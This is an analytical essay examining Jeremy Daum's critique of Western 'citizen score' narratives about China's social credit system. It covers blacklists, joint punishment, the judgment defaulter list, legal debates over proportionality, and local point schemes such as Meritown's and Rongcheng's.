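# Jeremy Daum's corrections to Western accounts of China's social credit system

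## The social credit system and the story of a citizen score

"Social credit system" is the Chinese government's umbrella name for many programmes that record, and often publicise, how well people, companies and public bodies obey the law and meet their obligations. *Xinyong*, the Chinese word translated as "credit", also means trust, and the programmes range from lending records to food-safety blacklists to school lessons about honesty. Many Western accounts instead describe a citizen score, a single number that rates a person's whole conduct and determines what that person may do. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, has argued since late 2017 that China has no such score and that the belief in one hides the system's real faults.

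### What the government planned

Press reports most often cite the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 14 June 2014. The planning outline begins by listing problems that had continued "in spite of repeated bans", including industrial accidents, unsafe food and drugs, commercial fraud, counterfeit goods, tax evasion, and academic misconduct. It attributes these to weak penalties for breaking trust, weak rewards for keeping it, and records on members of society that are too poor to show who does which.

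Daum gave concrete examples of these complaints in an interview, China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). A food company fined for a serious safety violation could reincorporate under another name, and customers would have no way to connect the new firm with the old one. A permanent number for each company, linked to the people who run it, was meant to prevent this. Daum had also heard estimates that two thirds of the population had no profile in the banks' credit records because they had never taken out a loan or a mortgage, which left banks with little information about them as borrowers. Some losing parties in court cases also did not pay judgments they could afford, and the planning outline asks for a higher rate of enforcement.

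The outline sorts its tasks under four headings: government, commerce, society and the courts. Government comes first, and the text calls the honesty of officials the "crux" of the whole effort. Under the other headings, it covers tax, pricing, construction, advertising, medicine, tourism and many other areas, industry by industry. When Daum extracted only the action items, the list still ran to 11 pages. The government wanted to have the basic laws and standards, credit records covering all of society, and working mechanisms of reward and punishment in place by 2020.

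The 2014 outline contains no citizen score, as Daum pointed out in *Untrustworthy*. However, it calls for complete nationwide credit records on individuals, and for credit rankings to be kept on file for lawyers, teachers, doctors, journalists and other professionals. It also tells the authorities to evaluate "the online behaviour of netizens" and record their rank. People who read it in 2014 therefore had some grounds to expect the state to start rating people.

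### The citizen-score account

Press reports soon treated the expected citizen score as a certainty. Fortune (2015) said that China intended to score each of its 1.3 billion citizens by 2020, using traffic violations, shopping patterns and social networks. Fortune (2016), following a Wall Street Journal report, described Hangzhou as one of more than 30 areas where local governments were compiling digital data on residents. It likened the plan to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology gone wrong. *The Global Age of Algorithm* singles out an Economist headline, which said that China had invented "the digital totalitarian state", as among the most hyperbolic.

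When an interviewer asked Daum which media he had in mind, he named Wired, which had run an article on how a three-digit score could determine a person's place in society. InsideHook's *The Shocking Emergence of Social Credit in China* summarised the article. It said that the government planned to rank the reputation of individuals, businesses and even officials by 2020, and that the privately run payment app Alipay had "already established a similar system", which gave each user a number between 350 and 950.

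The US vice president repeated this account in a speech at the Hudson Institute in Washington on 4 October 2018. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) described the "Social Credit Score" as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" and listed it among abuses that included internet censorship, the persecution of Christians and the mass imprisonment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

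The legal scholars Chen and Cheung raised a more careful version of the worry in *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (2018). Chinese data protection law at the time neither clearly defined personal data nor gave people much control over it. They argued that this put individuals at risk of becoming "transparent selves before the state", unsure what feeds into their scores or how the state combines them with other information. Kobie (2019) interviewed Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute for *The complicated truth about China's social credit system*, in Wired's British edition. Hoffman said that rules that look apolitical can turn political whenever the Communist Party chooses, and that the people subject to them have no genuine protection. These concerns are harder to dismiss than the headlines because they mostly hold even if China never introduces a single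 citizen score, as long as the state gathers records on everyone and the courts do not restrain it.

The popular account also drew on real events and documents, and the official language was menacing. Pence quoted a "blueprint" under which the trustworthy would "roam everywhere under heaven" while the discredited could hardly take a single step. The planning outline, in the English translation on Rogier Creemers's site China Copyright and Media, says something similar in plainer words, that those who keep trust should benefit in all respects and "those breaking trust meet with difficulty at every step". That sentence is about agencies in different regions and departments sharing records and acting on them together, and it does not mention a score.

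The travel bans were real too. Liu Hu, a journalist who wrote about censorship and corruption, found that the Supreme People's Court had listed him as "not qualified" to buy a plane ticket. The listing also barred him from using some train lines, buying property and taking out loans. In a Globe and Mail interview that Kobie quotes, Liu said the authorities had shown him "no police warrant" and had given no formal warning. He was on the judgment defaulter list, the courts' register of people who are able to comply with a judgment but refuse. The ban did not result from a low score, though a reader who knew only that "social credit" had kept a critical journalist from flying could easily think it did.

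Some places did hand out points. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, started every resident at 1,000 and adjusted the total for conduct. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018), a report from the city for Foreign Policy, had a subtitle about a "massive experiment in ranking and monitoring Chinese citizens", and it entered the record of the US House of Representatives that July. An account that combined the official slogans, the travel bans and Rongcheng's points needed only a working national score to seem complete, and a private company appeared to be supplying one.

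### How a loyalty programme became the government's pilot

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, has run a credit record centre since 2006, but the centre had little information about people who had never borrowed. In January 2015, Beijing Review's *The Road to Credit* reported, the bank told eight companies with large amounts of data to prepare within six months to do their own personal credit reporting. The aim was to find out whether other kinds of data could show who would repay a loan. The eight included Tencent's credit arm and Sesame Credit (Zhima Credit in Chinese), a product of Ant Financial, which operates Alipay and is the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

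Sesame Credit was the most visible of the eight. Its app displayed the user's score on a dial that ran from red to green. In the second part of the China Law & Policy interview, Daum recalled that the company had often said early on that its data would reveal whether someone was trustworthy. According to Kobie, it counted time spent on video games against a customer and parenthood in the customer's favour. It also partnered with the dating site Baihe, where people could show their scores to prospective matches. All of this was advertising for a commercial product, but it used the same vocabulary of trust that the State Council had used a few months earlier.

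Reporters then treated the two as one. Global Voices wrote that the Chinese government had "started testing the system" by authorising credit companies, and that Sesame Credit measured a person's overall "goodness" as a citizen. ChinaTalk partly blames a widely shared video that the channel Extra Credits released in December 2015. Mareike Ohlberg of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told Kobie, much as Daum argues, that some media had presented private pilots such as Sesame Credit as the social credit system. Reports thus attributed a shop's interest in its customers' purchases to the state.

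The central bank, meanwhile, was losing patience with the eight companies. Wan Cunzhi, the official in charge of credit reporting there, explained why in April 2017 in Caixin Global's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System*. He said each firm was building a closed loop around its own business, which made it hard to share the data widely. Each also belonged to a larger group that sold other products, which gave it a conflict of interest when it rated people. The firms didn't fully know the rules on collecting credit information either, so their reports might contain errors. Daum adds that the scores predicted repayment poorly.

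In February 2018 the central bank issued its first personal credit licence to a new company, Baihang, rather than to any of the eight, as Yicai Global's *China Gives Green Light to First Government-Led Personal Credit Scoring Firm* reported. An industry body, the National Internet Finance Association of China, took 36% of Baihang's shares, and the eight companies took 8% each. Baihang was to collect records from online lenders and small consumer-finance firms that the banks' database missed. Wan said in Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018) that the companies' personal credit rating work would move into Baihang, while the rest of their business could continue as data services. Nearly three years later, none of the eight had obtained a formal licence, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Credit Reporting Firm Punished for Operating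 Without a Proper License* (2021).

Sesame Credit continued as what Daum called "not much more than a rewards or loyalty point system". Customers with good scores could skip deposits at partner companies, and those with bad scores lost only the perks. The Chinese government had examined the product for the narrower purpose of lending and declined to license it, though Western readers were introduced to it as the prototype of a state score.

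The separation was not complete, though. Ohlberg told Kobie that some cities had arranged to exchange data with Alibaba and Tencent and use it in assessing citizens. Kobie also reports that government trials already used some private data, with users' consent, according to Sesame Credit. This is a real reason for concern about particular cities, but it is far from a national score based on shopping habits.

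Language added to the confusion. Jamie Horsley, a colleague of Daum's at Yale, traced several of the misunderstandings in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, a response to Pence's speech published within weeks. English writers often translate *zhengxin*, the Chinese term for credit reporting, as "credit scoring", although the central bank's standard report on a borrower contains no score. Yicai and Caixin both translated Baihang's Chinese name, Baihang Zhengxin, as "Baihang Credit Scoring". The government also gives every company a "social credit code", which sounds like a rating but is a registration number. The central bank's credit centre does sell scores as a separate product, but they concern loans.

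### Daum and China Law Translate

Daum came to the subject from criminal procedure. He told China Law & Policy that he looks at how the state uses its power to enforce the lists. In his early posts, he repeatedly asked whether "credit" was giving the authorities a way to punish people without a court or a formal penalty decision. That question led him to the regulations, most of which existed only in Chinese.

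Daum published his corrections on China Law Translate, a site he had already founded to publish English translations of Chinese laws and regulations with commentary. The China Project's *Why the law matters in China* describes it as a wiki-style resource, and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) calls its translations open-source. For social credit, the site collected the planning outline, later rules from ministries and provinces, and Daum's explanations, so readers who doubted an explanation could check it against the translated rule. This method is limited because the text of a regulation shows what officials may do but much less about what they actually do, and that limit matters for the rest of his argument. Daum also drew on his many years of living in China, where he stayed until the pandemic.

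His series of posts on the site was called "Giving Credit". China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018), which summarised the series on 18 January 2018, dates the second instalment to December 2017. In that post, Daum compared the social credit regulations of Shanghai, Hebei, Hubei and Zhejiang and criticised parts of them. He called the criteria for some blacklists "unnervingly vague" and thought the limits on luxury spending looked vindictive. His sharpest warning was about a national rule on internet chat groups, which allowed companies to reduce a user's service because of an undefined credit level, without a criminal or administrative ruling. The next instalment, in January 2018, covered safeguards, including a ban on collecting information about religion, genetics or medical history as credit information.

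After Pence's speech, Daum turned to a wider audience. In *Social Credit Overview Podcast*, released on 31 October, Daum (2018) described social credit as "pretty mundane regulatory law with only a few new wrinkles". He thought Western audiences found it so gripping because they were anxious about where their own data went. The two-part China Law & Policy interview followed on 12 and 13 November. In 2019, Daum published *Untrustworthy*, a reply to the scholar Reijers, who had defined social credit systems by their surveillance, scores, and rewards and punishments. Daum objected that this definition came from neither Chinese law nor Chinese practice.

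By 2022 Daum was known as a debunker, and podcasts invited him on for that reason. The China Project interviewed him that February. He also appeared that year on The Spectator's *Mythbusting the social credit system* with Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute, who had just published a long study of the system. More than four years after the first posts, the programme's introduction still began with the opaque algorithm and the score that keeps people off planes. By then Chinese internet users had made "-278 points: Immediate execution" a joke about the score.

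In the 2018 podcast, Daum pointed out that the Chinese state has plenty of blunter tools for controlling people and is "not terribly shy" about using them. He argued that people have limited outrage and should direct it at the right targets, and that errors make the press less credible. After seeing the coverage of a subject he knew, he said, he found it harder to believe reports on more important matters in China that he knew less about.

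## Daum's account of how social credit works

Daum said in the October 2018 podcast that the many programmes called "social credit" are all based on a belief that keeping records will make people more honest. He sorts them into three categories: financial credit reporting, regulatory enforcement and moral education.

### Three parts under one name

Financial credit reporting assesses whether borrowers will repay loans, and it included the trial that Sesame Credit took part in. Regulatory enforcement is meant to make companies and people obey the law, mostly through blacklists, which are lists of serious violators that regulators and courts publish. The third part is meant to promote honesty as a public value through school lessons, talks for retirees and publicity for role models. Daum, who had a photograph of three "model families" from his own neighbourhood, told China Law & Policy that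 they had "probably got a fruit basket or something".

Each part also has its own vocabulary. Lending records are called *zhengxin* (credit reporting), regulators use the term *shehui xinyong* (social credit), and the moral campaigns use the language of personal integrity. Daum thinks the shared English label leads people to assume that the blacklists and lending records feed into the moral campaigns, and that everything produces a single judgment of a person. He called the parts "very siloed". In *Untrustworthy*, he allowed for some overlap, since a fraud conviction would matter to a lender, a regulator and a moral campaigner, but he still thought people should assess each part separately.

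His division fits the records better than it fits the official language. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and its central bank, the People's Bank of China, issued the central rules on blacklists and on "red lists", which name people and firms for good conduct. In their 2017 guiding opinions on managing both kinds of list, *关于加强和规范守信联合激励和失信联合惩戒对象名单管理工作的指导意见*, the agencies make cultivating "core socialist values" the basis of this work, using the language of moral education in a document about enforcement. Engelmann (2021) counted 273 blacklists and 154 red lists across China's provinces and found that they mostly served law enforcement and industry regulation, as Daum's account would predict. Some of the red lists, however, rewarded political and moral behaviour.

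Daum has conceded that the moral part of social credit is the hardest to define. At a 2020 event, summarised in the Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*, he called the idea of integrity "loosey and vague". He also said that the laws are mainly aimed at companies and that most of the data consists of loan records, permits and penalties.

### From an identity number to a blacklist

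Daum regards enforcement as by far the most active of the three parts, and he explains it in steps. The first is to link every record to a specific person or organisation. Each citizen has an identification number, and each company or other organisation has a social credit code, which replaced its older licence numbers. People must give their real names to open a bank account, get a phone number or connect to the internet. Each person may hold only a limited number of phone numbers, so that nobody can take out 20 and hand them to friends. Users of an online service can usually still appear under an alias, but the company must know who they are. This in effect creates a file on each person, which Daum noted people often compare to the *dang'an*, the personal dossiers that Chinese institutions have long kept.

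Most of the file is public credit information, the records that government bodies create in their ordinary work, such as permits, licences and fines. In The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), Daum said that the system involved collecting little new information. Instead, agencies began to share the information they already had and to make much of it public. For example, a fine that once only the food safety regulator knew about became visible to customers and other regulators.

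Each regulator then writes standards for its own blacklist. It can list people only for violations in its own field, and Daum told China Law & Policy that the threshold for listing is usually high. Often the regulator must first have imposed a formal administrative penalty. Lesser violations put people on a warning list, which some agencies call a "key scrutiny list". The immediate effects are also limited to that field. A food producer with a bad record can expect more inspections, while one with a good record can expect fewer and may get faster service. Daum described this to The China Project as a way for regulators to decide where to spend their time.

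About once a month, the regulators send their new entries to a central platform, which Daum said "sounds way menacing until you realize it's a website". At the Asia Society event, he said that the laws call for ordinary spreadsheets and that he saw little or no automation in the plans.

A person or company that appears on three or more warning lists in different fields can be put on the more alarmingly named "big data warning list", and any further misconduct then moves them up to the blacklists. Daum explained that the only data work is checking whether the same name is on three lists at once. The check does not use purchases or friendships to predict anything. Still, the rule lets minor trouble in unrelated fields add up to something serious, which a strictly industry-by-industry system would not do.

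Daum overstates the procedural protections in the blacklist rules. He said that most of them require the agency to notify people both before it lists them and when it does, and that people can then ask for an administrative review or go to court, though he granted that they might find these remedies unreliable. Researchers at the University of Cologne found that a quarter of the rules for particular industries, and most of the provincial ones, set up no notification procedure, so Daum's "most" is fair only for the industry rules. Some rules treated publication of the blacklist as the notice. Only rules that required notice before listing also allowed a review beforehand.

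### When other agencies join in

Joint punishment extends the consequences of a violation beyond the field in which it occurred. Government bodies sign memoranda of understanding, agreeing to act against people on one another's blacklists. In October 2018, Daum counted 37 of these memoranda, all of them public. The State Council had set out the principle in 2016, in opinions that China Copyright and Media translated: "let the promise-keeper benefit and the trust-breaker face restrictions".

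Daum illustrates the process with a company that sells poisoned milk powder. The food safety regulator penalises the company and blacklists it, along with the people responsible. Those people may not run another milk powder plant for a set period, and they can't escape the record by registering a new firm because it is attached to their own identification numbers. Agencies in other fields can then count the listing against the company when it bids for government projects or asks for public money, and against its managers when they apply for professional licences. Daum wrote that a listing for tainted food can even affect an application to run a securities business.

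The NDRC's memorandum on the insurance industry, *关于对保险领域违法失信相关责任主体实施联合惩戒的合作备忘录*, follows the same pattern. It applies to insurers, their staff and others whom the insurance regulator has found to have committed serious violations. More than 30 central bodies joined it, including the police ministry, the tax and customs authorities, the civil aviation authority and the Communist Youth League. Under its terms, officials use the violation as a reference when deciding whether someone may set up a securities, fund management, futures, loan guarantee or microloan company. A reference is weaker than a ban and leaves the decision to the official handling the application, so the applicant may find it hard to tell how much the violation mattered.

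After reading the memoranda, Daum concluded that joint punishment is mostly "coercive rather than punitive", meaning that it presses people to meet outstanding obligations. His example was an unpaid securities fine. The civil aviation authority can bar someone from flying for not paying the fine, and that person can fly again after paying. When the authority bars people who start fights at the boarding gate, by contrast, it is penalising misconduct in its own field. The distinction is useful, but it fits the milk powder case much less well. The company's manager cannot do anything to restore a licence and has to wait until the listing ends, so for the manager joint punishment works much like an extra penalty.

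The securities example also complicates Daum's later claim, made in 2019, that limits on air travel and other expensive purchases are "essentially unique" to the courts' blacklist. A few months earlier, he had described the no-fly list as including people whom the courts had not listed. The courts probably account for most of the bans, but they are not the only source.

China has since set some limits on the practice. The NDRC and People's Bank of China's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025), an official explanation of the current national catalogue of penalties, gives 14 permitted measures. Government agencies may not go beyond these unless a law, regulation or central policy document provides otherwise. The 14 still include limits on spending, leaving the country and schooling.

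### The judgment defaulter list

The penalties that made social credit famous come mainly from the judgment defaulter list, which reporters often mistook for the whole social credit system. Daum insisted on using the list's full name because some reporters had also imagined a general blacklist for people whose score fell too low.

Suppose a businessman loses a lawsuit and does not pay, although he has the money. The winner goes to the court's enforcement division, which orders payment. If the businessman still refuses, the court can put him on the list. He then cannot buy plane tickets or travel on the best trains, and his children cannot attend expensive private schools. If the debtor is a company, the restrictions can reach its chief executive. This can also happen to someone who has never been sued, because an agency can ask the court to enforce an unpaid fine.

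These are limits on "high spending", meant to stop people who owe money under a judgment from spending it on comfort before they pay. Chinese courts can also seize assets, but Daum said this had not worked well enough, partly because debtors move their assets out of reach. Enforcing judgments was one of the courts' best-known difficulties. In January 2016 the Supreme People's Court signed a memorandum on it with 43 other central institutions, which the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, described as apparently the largest of its type.

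Some places also publicly shame people on the list. In one that Daum had heard of, anyone who phones a listed person first hears a recorded warning about that person. People on the list have said they feel pressure from those around them. Daum did not claim that the list makes more people pay, and he suggested to China Law & Policy that someone should study whether it does.

The debtor gets off the list by paying, by doing whatever else the judgment requires, or by showing the court that he should never have been listed, for instance because he is unable to pay. This last route matters because the list is supposed to cover only people who are able to comply, and Daum admitted that it had less procedure than it should. People had trouble finding out why the court had listed them or how to get off, much as the journalist Liu Hu had complained. Daum attributed this mainly to bureaucracy. Years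 later, *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025) reported that the Supreme People's Court had issued model cases on strictly separating debtors who will not pay from those who cannot.

Daum recalled, without the monthly report in front of him, that the courts had added over 220,000 people to the list in September 2018. CCAS, an Indian research group, cites a November 2017 report in China's *Legal Daily* that counted 8.7 million people on the list since 2013. If that is a running total, it comes to about 180,000 a month, which makes Daum's figure plausible. The monthly report also counts people removed from the list, so the number added is a poor guide to how many people are under restrictions at any one time.

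Daum agreed with his interviewer, Elizabeth Lynch, that New York State applies "the same concept" when it takes driving licences from people with large tax debts. He thought the American penalty made less sense in one respect, because people who can't drive find it harder to earn the money they owe.

### Would a universal score be of any use?

None of these steps requires a general score, and Daum argues that one would be of little use to anyone. He gives the example of a restaurant with an "A" on the wall, where customers want to know whether the kitchen is clean. If the grade also covers how often the chef visits his grandmother and whether he speeds, the restaurant could get an "A" in a week when seven customers got food poisoning. Banks want to know who will repay and the police want to know who is likely to commit crimes, and a score that mixes everything together helps neither. In 2022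 he told The China Project that a single score means "turning big data into small data", since it hides the details that made the data worth collecting.

This is a convincing account of what regulators need. A food inspector with access to a company's hygiene record gains almost nothing from a number that also reflects its taxes. In the same interview, Daum acknowledged that a record in one field might be relevant in another, because some people may be generally more willing to follow rules than others. The big data warning list depends on that assumption. But both points support looking at a few other records, and neither requires a single number.

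The argument fits less well with how people actually make decisions. Daum himself told China Law & Policy that anyone who has hired staff or handled admissions looks for a quick way to rule people out, and will rely to some extent on any black mark, even one based on an unfair rule. He gave the example of American arrest records, which can follow people for years after they have been cleared. An employer with 500 applications might well use a general score even if it contained very little information about any of the applicants.

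It also leaves out deterrence. If every offence lowered a number that affected loans, jobs and travel, people would have a reason to avoid every offence, even though a bank or an inspector could not tell from the number what they had done. Chinese leaders have said openly that they want this kind of pressure. The NDRC and People's Bank of China's *关于对失信主体加强信用监管的通知* (2018), a notice on stricter supervision of those who break trust, cites Xi Jinping's demand for a system in which a breach of trust in one place brings restrictions everywhere, so that people "dare not" break trust. Daum was aware of this motive, and said in the podcast that the government has an interest in exaggerating how much data it can collect and analyse, because it wants people to believe that misconduct will be caught.

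Some local officials also saw a use for scores. Han (2019), in *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’*, quoted a central bank official as saying that certain local authorities were still enthusiastic about their scoring projects and considered them major achievements. A local NDRC official asked for more tolerance of what Han called a "new social management system". A crude score may be better suited to managing residents than to inspecting kitchens.

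The restaurant example explains why China's regulators built lists instead of a score, but it does not show that the state would never want a score. Joint punishment is a better reason to doubt that the state needs one. It already produces much of the deterrence, because a serious violation in one field leads to penalties in others without any agency having to calculate a score.

### The dangers Daum names

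Daum has criticised the social credit system from the start, though his corrections can give the impression that he finds it harmless. His first concern is anonymity. Once every phone number and online account is tied to a real name, the records can add up to a detailed picture of someone's private life. He was thinking of political dissidents, as well as gay people, Christians and others whose lives or opinions are unpopular. He told China Law & Policy that Chinese social credit rules include many provisions on protecting personal information, but that they protect it from outsiders and do little to keep it from the government.

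Daum also objects that the courts treat very different judgments alike. A defendant who refuses to make a formal apology, or to visit his mother more often, can face the same restrictions as a company that refuses to clean up an environmental disaster or to compensate children poisoned by its food. Judges have some discretion over the restrictions, but Daum's impression was that most defaulters get the full set of spending limits.

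Daum fears that joint punishment makes room for "additional punishments disguised as credit consequences". The law already sets a penalty for each offence, and he thinks other agencies should not be able to add to it so easily. Chinese lawyers also dispute whether the agencies have the power to do so. In the worst case, he said, the state might extend the full range of court restrictions to other kinds of violation and create an "outlaw system", in which people who break the rules lose society's protection. He did not think this was happening in 2018, but he pointed out that the courts' list was already broad, since any agency owed an unpaid fine could take the case to court.

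When a company breaks the law, penalties can also apply to its legal representative, some of its shareholders, and whoever actually controls it. Daum called this one of the most invasive parts of the plans, but thought it would be popular in the United States, where many people resent executives who leave a disgraced company with a fortune. Some of the people penalized, however, may have had no part in the violation or not known about it.

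Daum's main reassurance is that social credit enforces existing obligations, but this is reassuring only to the extent that those obligations are fair. China punishes speech and religious practice that he believes should be legal, and better enforcement makes those laws worse. He still considers this a different injustice from a state judging each person's worth as a citizen, and one that people would have to fight differently. In his early posts, which China Digital Times excerpted, he advised looking for problems in social credit wherever Chinese regulation was already objectionable.

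Daum's sharpest early warning was about the chat-group rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them on 7 September 2017 for services such as WeChat groups, and they took effect on 8 October, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided through Online Chat Groups*. Companies had to check users' real identities, and the people who ran a group became responsible for what its members posted. Under Article 7, companies also had to give each user a credit level and provide services to match it.

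Daum called reducing a user's access on this basis "very new and very dangerous". Each company would probably invent its own scale. Companies also had reason to be too strict, because they faced real consequences for failing to stop a rule-breaker but had little to lose by restricting too many people. He thought this was the part of social credit closest to the nightmare of everybody rating everybody else.

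This warning is hard to reconcile with Daum's later account. In the podcast, ten months after that post, he asked listeners to put aside any idea of citizens rating each other or the government rating them, because "that isn't part of it", and he did not mention the chat-group rules among his concerns. The companies' ratings covered only their own services, so they were far from a citizen score. But the state had ordered private companies to rate people and treat them accordingly, and a user could receive a low rating without breaking a law.

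## Whether social credit punishes only breaches of law

Daum's view that social credit mostly enforces existing obligations depends on what people lose points or privileges for. In *Untrustworthy*, he wrote that the records concern "compliance with legal and contractual obligations in social and economic activity", a definition he took from the city of Xiamen's regulation. He knew that a few dozen places ran local schemes that add and deduct points for residents' conduct, but he wrote that residents lost points for violating legal obligations and that the schemes did not assess behaviour as a whole. If he is right, no local scheme has penalised anyone for something that was lawful before the scheme began.

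Chinese legislators still use this definition. The city of Chaoyang, in Liaoning province, adopted a social credit regulation in June 2026 that defines social credit as how far people and organisations act in good faith and keep their statutory or agreed obligations. The definition therefore covers breaches of contract as well as breaches of law.

Daum made the argument at more length after the State Council's General Office released drafts of two national directories in 2021, one listing the data that agencies could record and the other the penalties they could impose. *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, his October 2021 article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, described social credit as "an extension of the law rather than an independent rule-making authority". Daum wrote that the system had brought new ways of enforcing rules, but that agencies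 needed a legal basis for every record and every penalty, so it could not create offences of its own.

Daum did not mean this as praise, and in the same article he repeated his warning that enforcement is only as fair as the laws behind it. The drafts are better evidence of what the central government wanted from 2021 onwards than of what local officials were doing in 2019, when he made his claim about the point schemes.

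### The insincere apology

In her Wall Street Journal commentary *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017), Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, described a case that seems to fit Daum's claim and still looks unjust. In 2013, the lawyer Li Xiaolin defended a man accused of rape and gave the man's family a copy of his defence statement, which they posted online without his knowledge. The alleged victim sued Li for defamation and won, and in 2015 a Beijing court ordered him to apologise. He sent the court a written apology and forgot about the matter.

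On a work trip the next year, more than 1,200 miles from home, Li tried to buy a plane ticket and the booking system rejected his identity card. The court had decided that his apology was "insincere", partly because he had dated it 1 April, and had put him on the judgment defaulter list. No official would talk to him for three weeks. A second apology got him off the travel blacklist, but by then he had found he was also on a list that stopped him from applying for credit cards, and the court wanted another apology.

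Wang also explained how the journalist Liu Hu came to be on the list. Liu had lost a defamation case over an article that accused someone of extortion, and the court was going to publish an apology in a newspaper at his expense. He wired the money but did not learn that it had failed to arrive until months later, when he ran into the travel ban and a court official told him. Liu corrected the mistake, but the court now wanted several times the going rate for such an apology. He sued the court and heard nothing back.

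Wang repeated parts of the citizen-score account in the same article, including the claim that the government was rating people on their shopping habits. That doesn't weaken her two cases, which concern a real blacklist. She accepted that the authorities may enforce legitimate court orders, and both men were subject to one. She was troubled that the courts acted arbitrarily and gave the men no notice or chance to object. Li could not have known he was in breach until he was penalized, because the breach depended on an official's opinion of his letter. A rule that social credit may punish only violations gives little protection when the body that imposes the penalty also decides, without a hearing, what counts as a violation.

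The rules made such surprises likely. Researchers at the University of Cologne found that blacklist rules generally did not cover notifying people of the penalties, because the body that draws up a list is usually not the one that imposes them. Where people could ask for a review before being listed, none of the rules suspended the process during the review.

Publication also has effects that no law fixes in advance. Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu, introducing their research on how the state publishes information about the "untrustworthy", agree with Daum that social credit can't work as an Orwellian surveillance tool, but they still consider it an ambitious and transformative way to govern. Trauth-Goik and Sel (2022), in *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*, describe how people shun those named on the lists, stop doing business with them or press them to pay their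 debts. The state publicises the lists so that the public will take part in the punishment. A court can set a fine in proportion to an offence, but it has much less control over how a debtor's neighbours and customers react.

### Whether joint punishment is lawful

Even when a violation is beyond doubt, Chinese jurists dispute whether other agencies may add penalties of their own. Von Blomberg and Ahl (2024), in *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China*, reviewed this literature, which English-language writers had barely noticed. The jurists found joint punishment hard to reconcile with four principles of Chinese law:

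- Law-based administration, under which agencies need legal authority for what they do.
- Proportionality, under which a measure should not be harsher than its purpose requires.
- The ban on double sanctioning, or penalising someone twice for the same act.
- The ban on "improper connection", or attaching a consequence to a matter that has nothing to do with it.

Daum's own example, in which a listing for tainted food counts against an application to run a securities business, raises at least the last two. The food company broke the law, so the case fits his claim about offences. The jurists object that a lawful reason for the first penalty does not make the others lawful. Daum acknowledged the dispute in 2019, writing that the legality of the travel restrictions, and how long they should last, were "hotly debated topics in Chinese legal circles". His claim is therefore stronger as an account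 of what triggers penalties than as an account of the penalties themselves.

Penalties were also sometimes disproportionate in practice. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), a study by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), cites a case in Wuhan in which a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than $100, led to a ban on leaving the country. People who owed such sums were on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion yuan. Some state schools also refused to admit children whose parents were on the list, although the restriction was meant for expensive private schools.

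Yongxi Chen, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, treats the restrictions on "trust-breakers" as punishments in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence* (2024), and finds that many of them ignore how far the person was to blame. He argues that they are also out of proportion to what the person did, because officials care too much about deterrence. The restrictions abandon principles that China's legal reforms had generally followed since 1980. In Chen's view, a new law formally approving the restrictions would give them a legal basis but would not fix these problems. In his China Brief article, Daum instead asks whether a rule authorises the penalty.

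### A city with 389 rules

Local point schemes offer a more direct test, because their rulebooks list the conduct for which people lose points. In April 2019, Caixin Global reported that a growing number of cities, including Suzhou and Xiamen, had introduced scores for every adult resident.

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas checked one city's rulebook against Chinese law in a 2024 article, which Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summarised in *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*. The city, which they call "Meritown" to keep it anonymous, has about a million people, and officials regard its scheme as a national model. The researchers worked mainly from the city's 2019 regulation and 45 other policy documents. They also observed three communities between 2019 and 2022 and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. They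 searched two databases of Chinese law to see whether each kind of conduct in the regulation already carried a legal penalty.

Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points, which put them at level A on an eight-level scale from AAA down to D. The traffic police, banks and other bodies supplied data, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees reported everyday matters such as how people disposed of their rubbish. Of the 389 rules, 124 gave points for good conduct and 265 punished bad conduct. The law already covered 66% of the offences, and 83% of the 71 "severe" ones, which lowered a person's level at once. A conviction for drunk driving, for example, took someone from AAA to B.

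Most of the scheme worked as Daum said, but about a third of the offences had no existing legal penalty. That would be around 90 of the 265 punitive rules, if the percentage applies to all of them. SCCEI describes these rules as extending the local government's authority into moral and social matters beyond the law. Political conduct made up a quarter of the severe offences, more than any other type, and two thirds of the political offences concerned petitioning the local government. Petitioning, or taking a grievance to the authorities, is legal in China, though local officials often discourage it.

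Other rules penalised conduct that an employer might object to but that is hardly criminal. Government staff lost points for playing cards at work or being rude to the people they served. The head of a company that went bankrupt could lose 50 points. During the pandemic, the city quickly added rules, including a 10-point deduction for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control.

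Yang (2022) reported in MIT Technology Review that Rongcheng's 2016 rules deducted 50 points for spreading "harmful" information on WeChat, forums or blogs. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters online about a medical dispute.

Daum's claim about the point schemes, which he published in 2019, the year of the Meritown regulation, is therefore wrong as he stated it. But the one-third figure comes from an unusual scheme. The researchers chose Meritown's partly because it covered more kinds of behaviour than any other, and a more ordinary scheme would probably have stayed closer to the law. SCCEI counts only 19 point schemes among about 330 Chinese cities.

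### What a low score cost

Daum also argued that the points hardly mattered. He wrote that a drunk driver is likely to worry more about the criminal penalty than about a lower score, and that even the best-known schemes affected daily life so little that most citizens had never noticed them.

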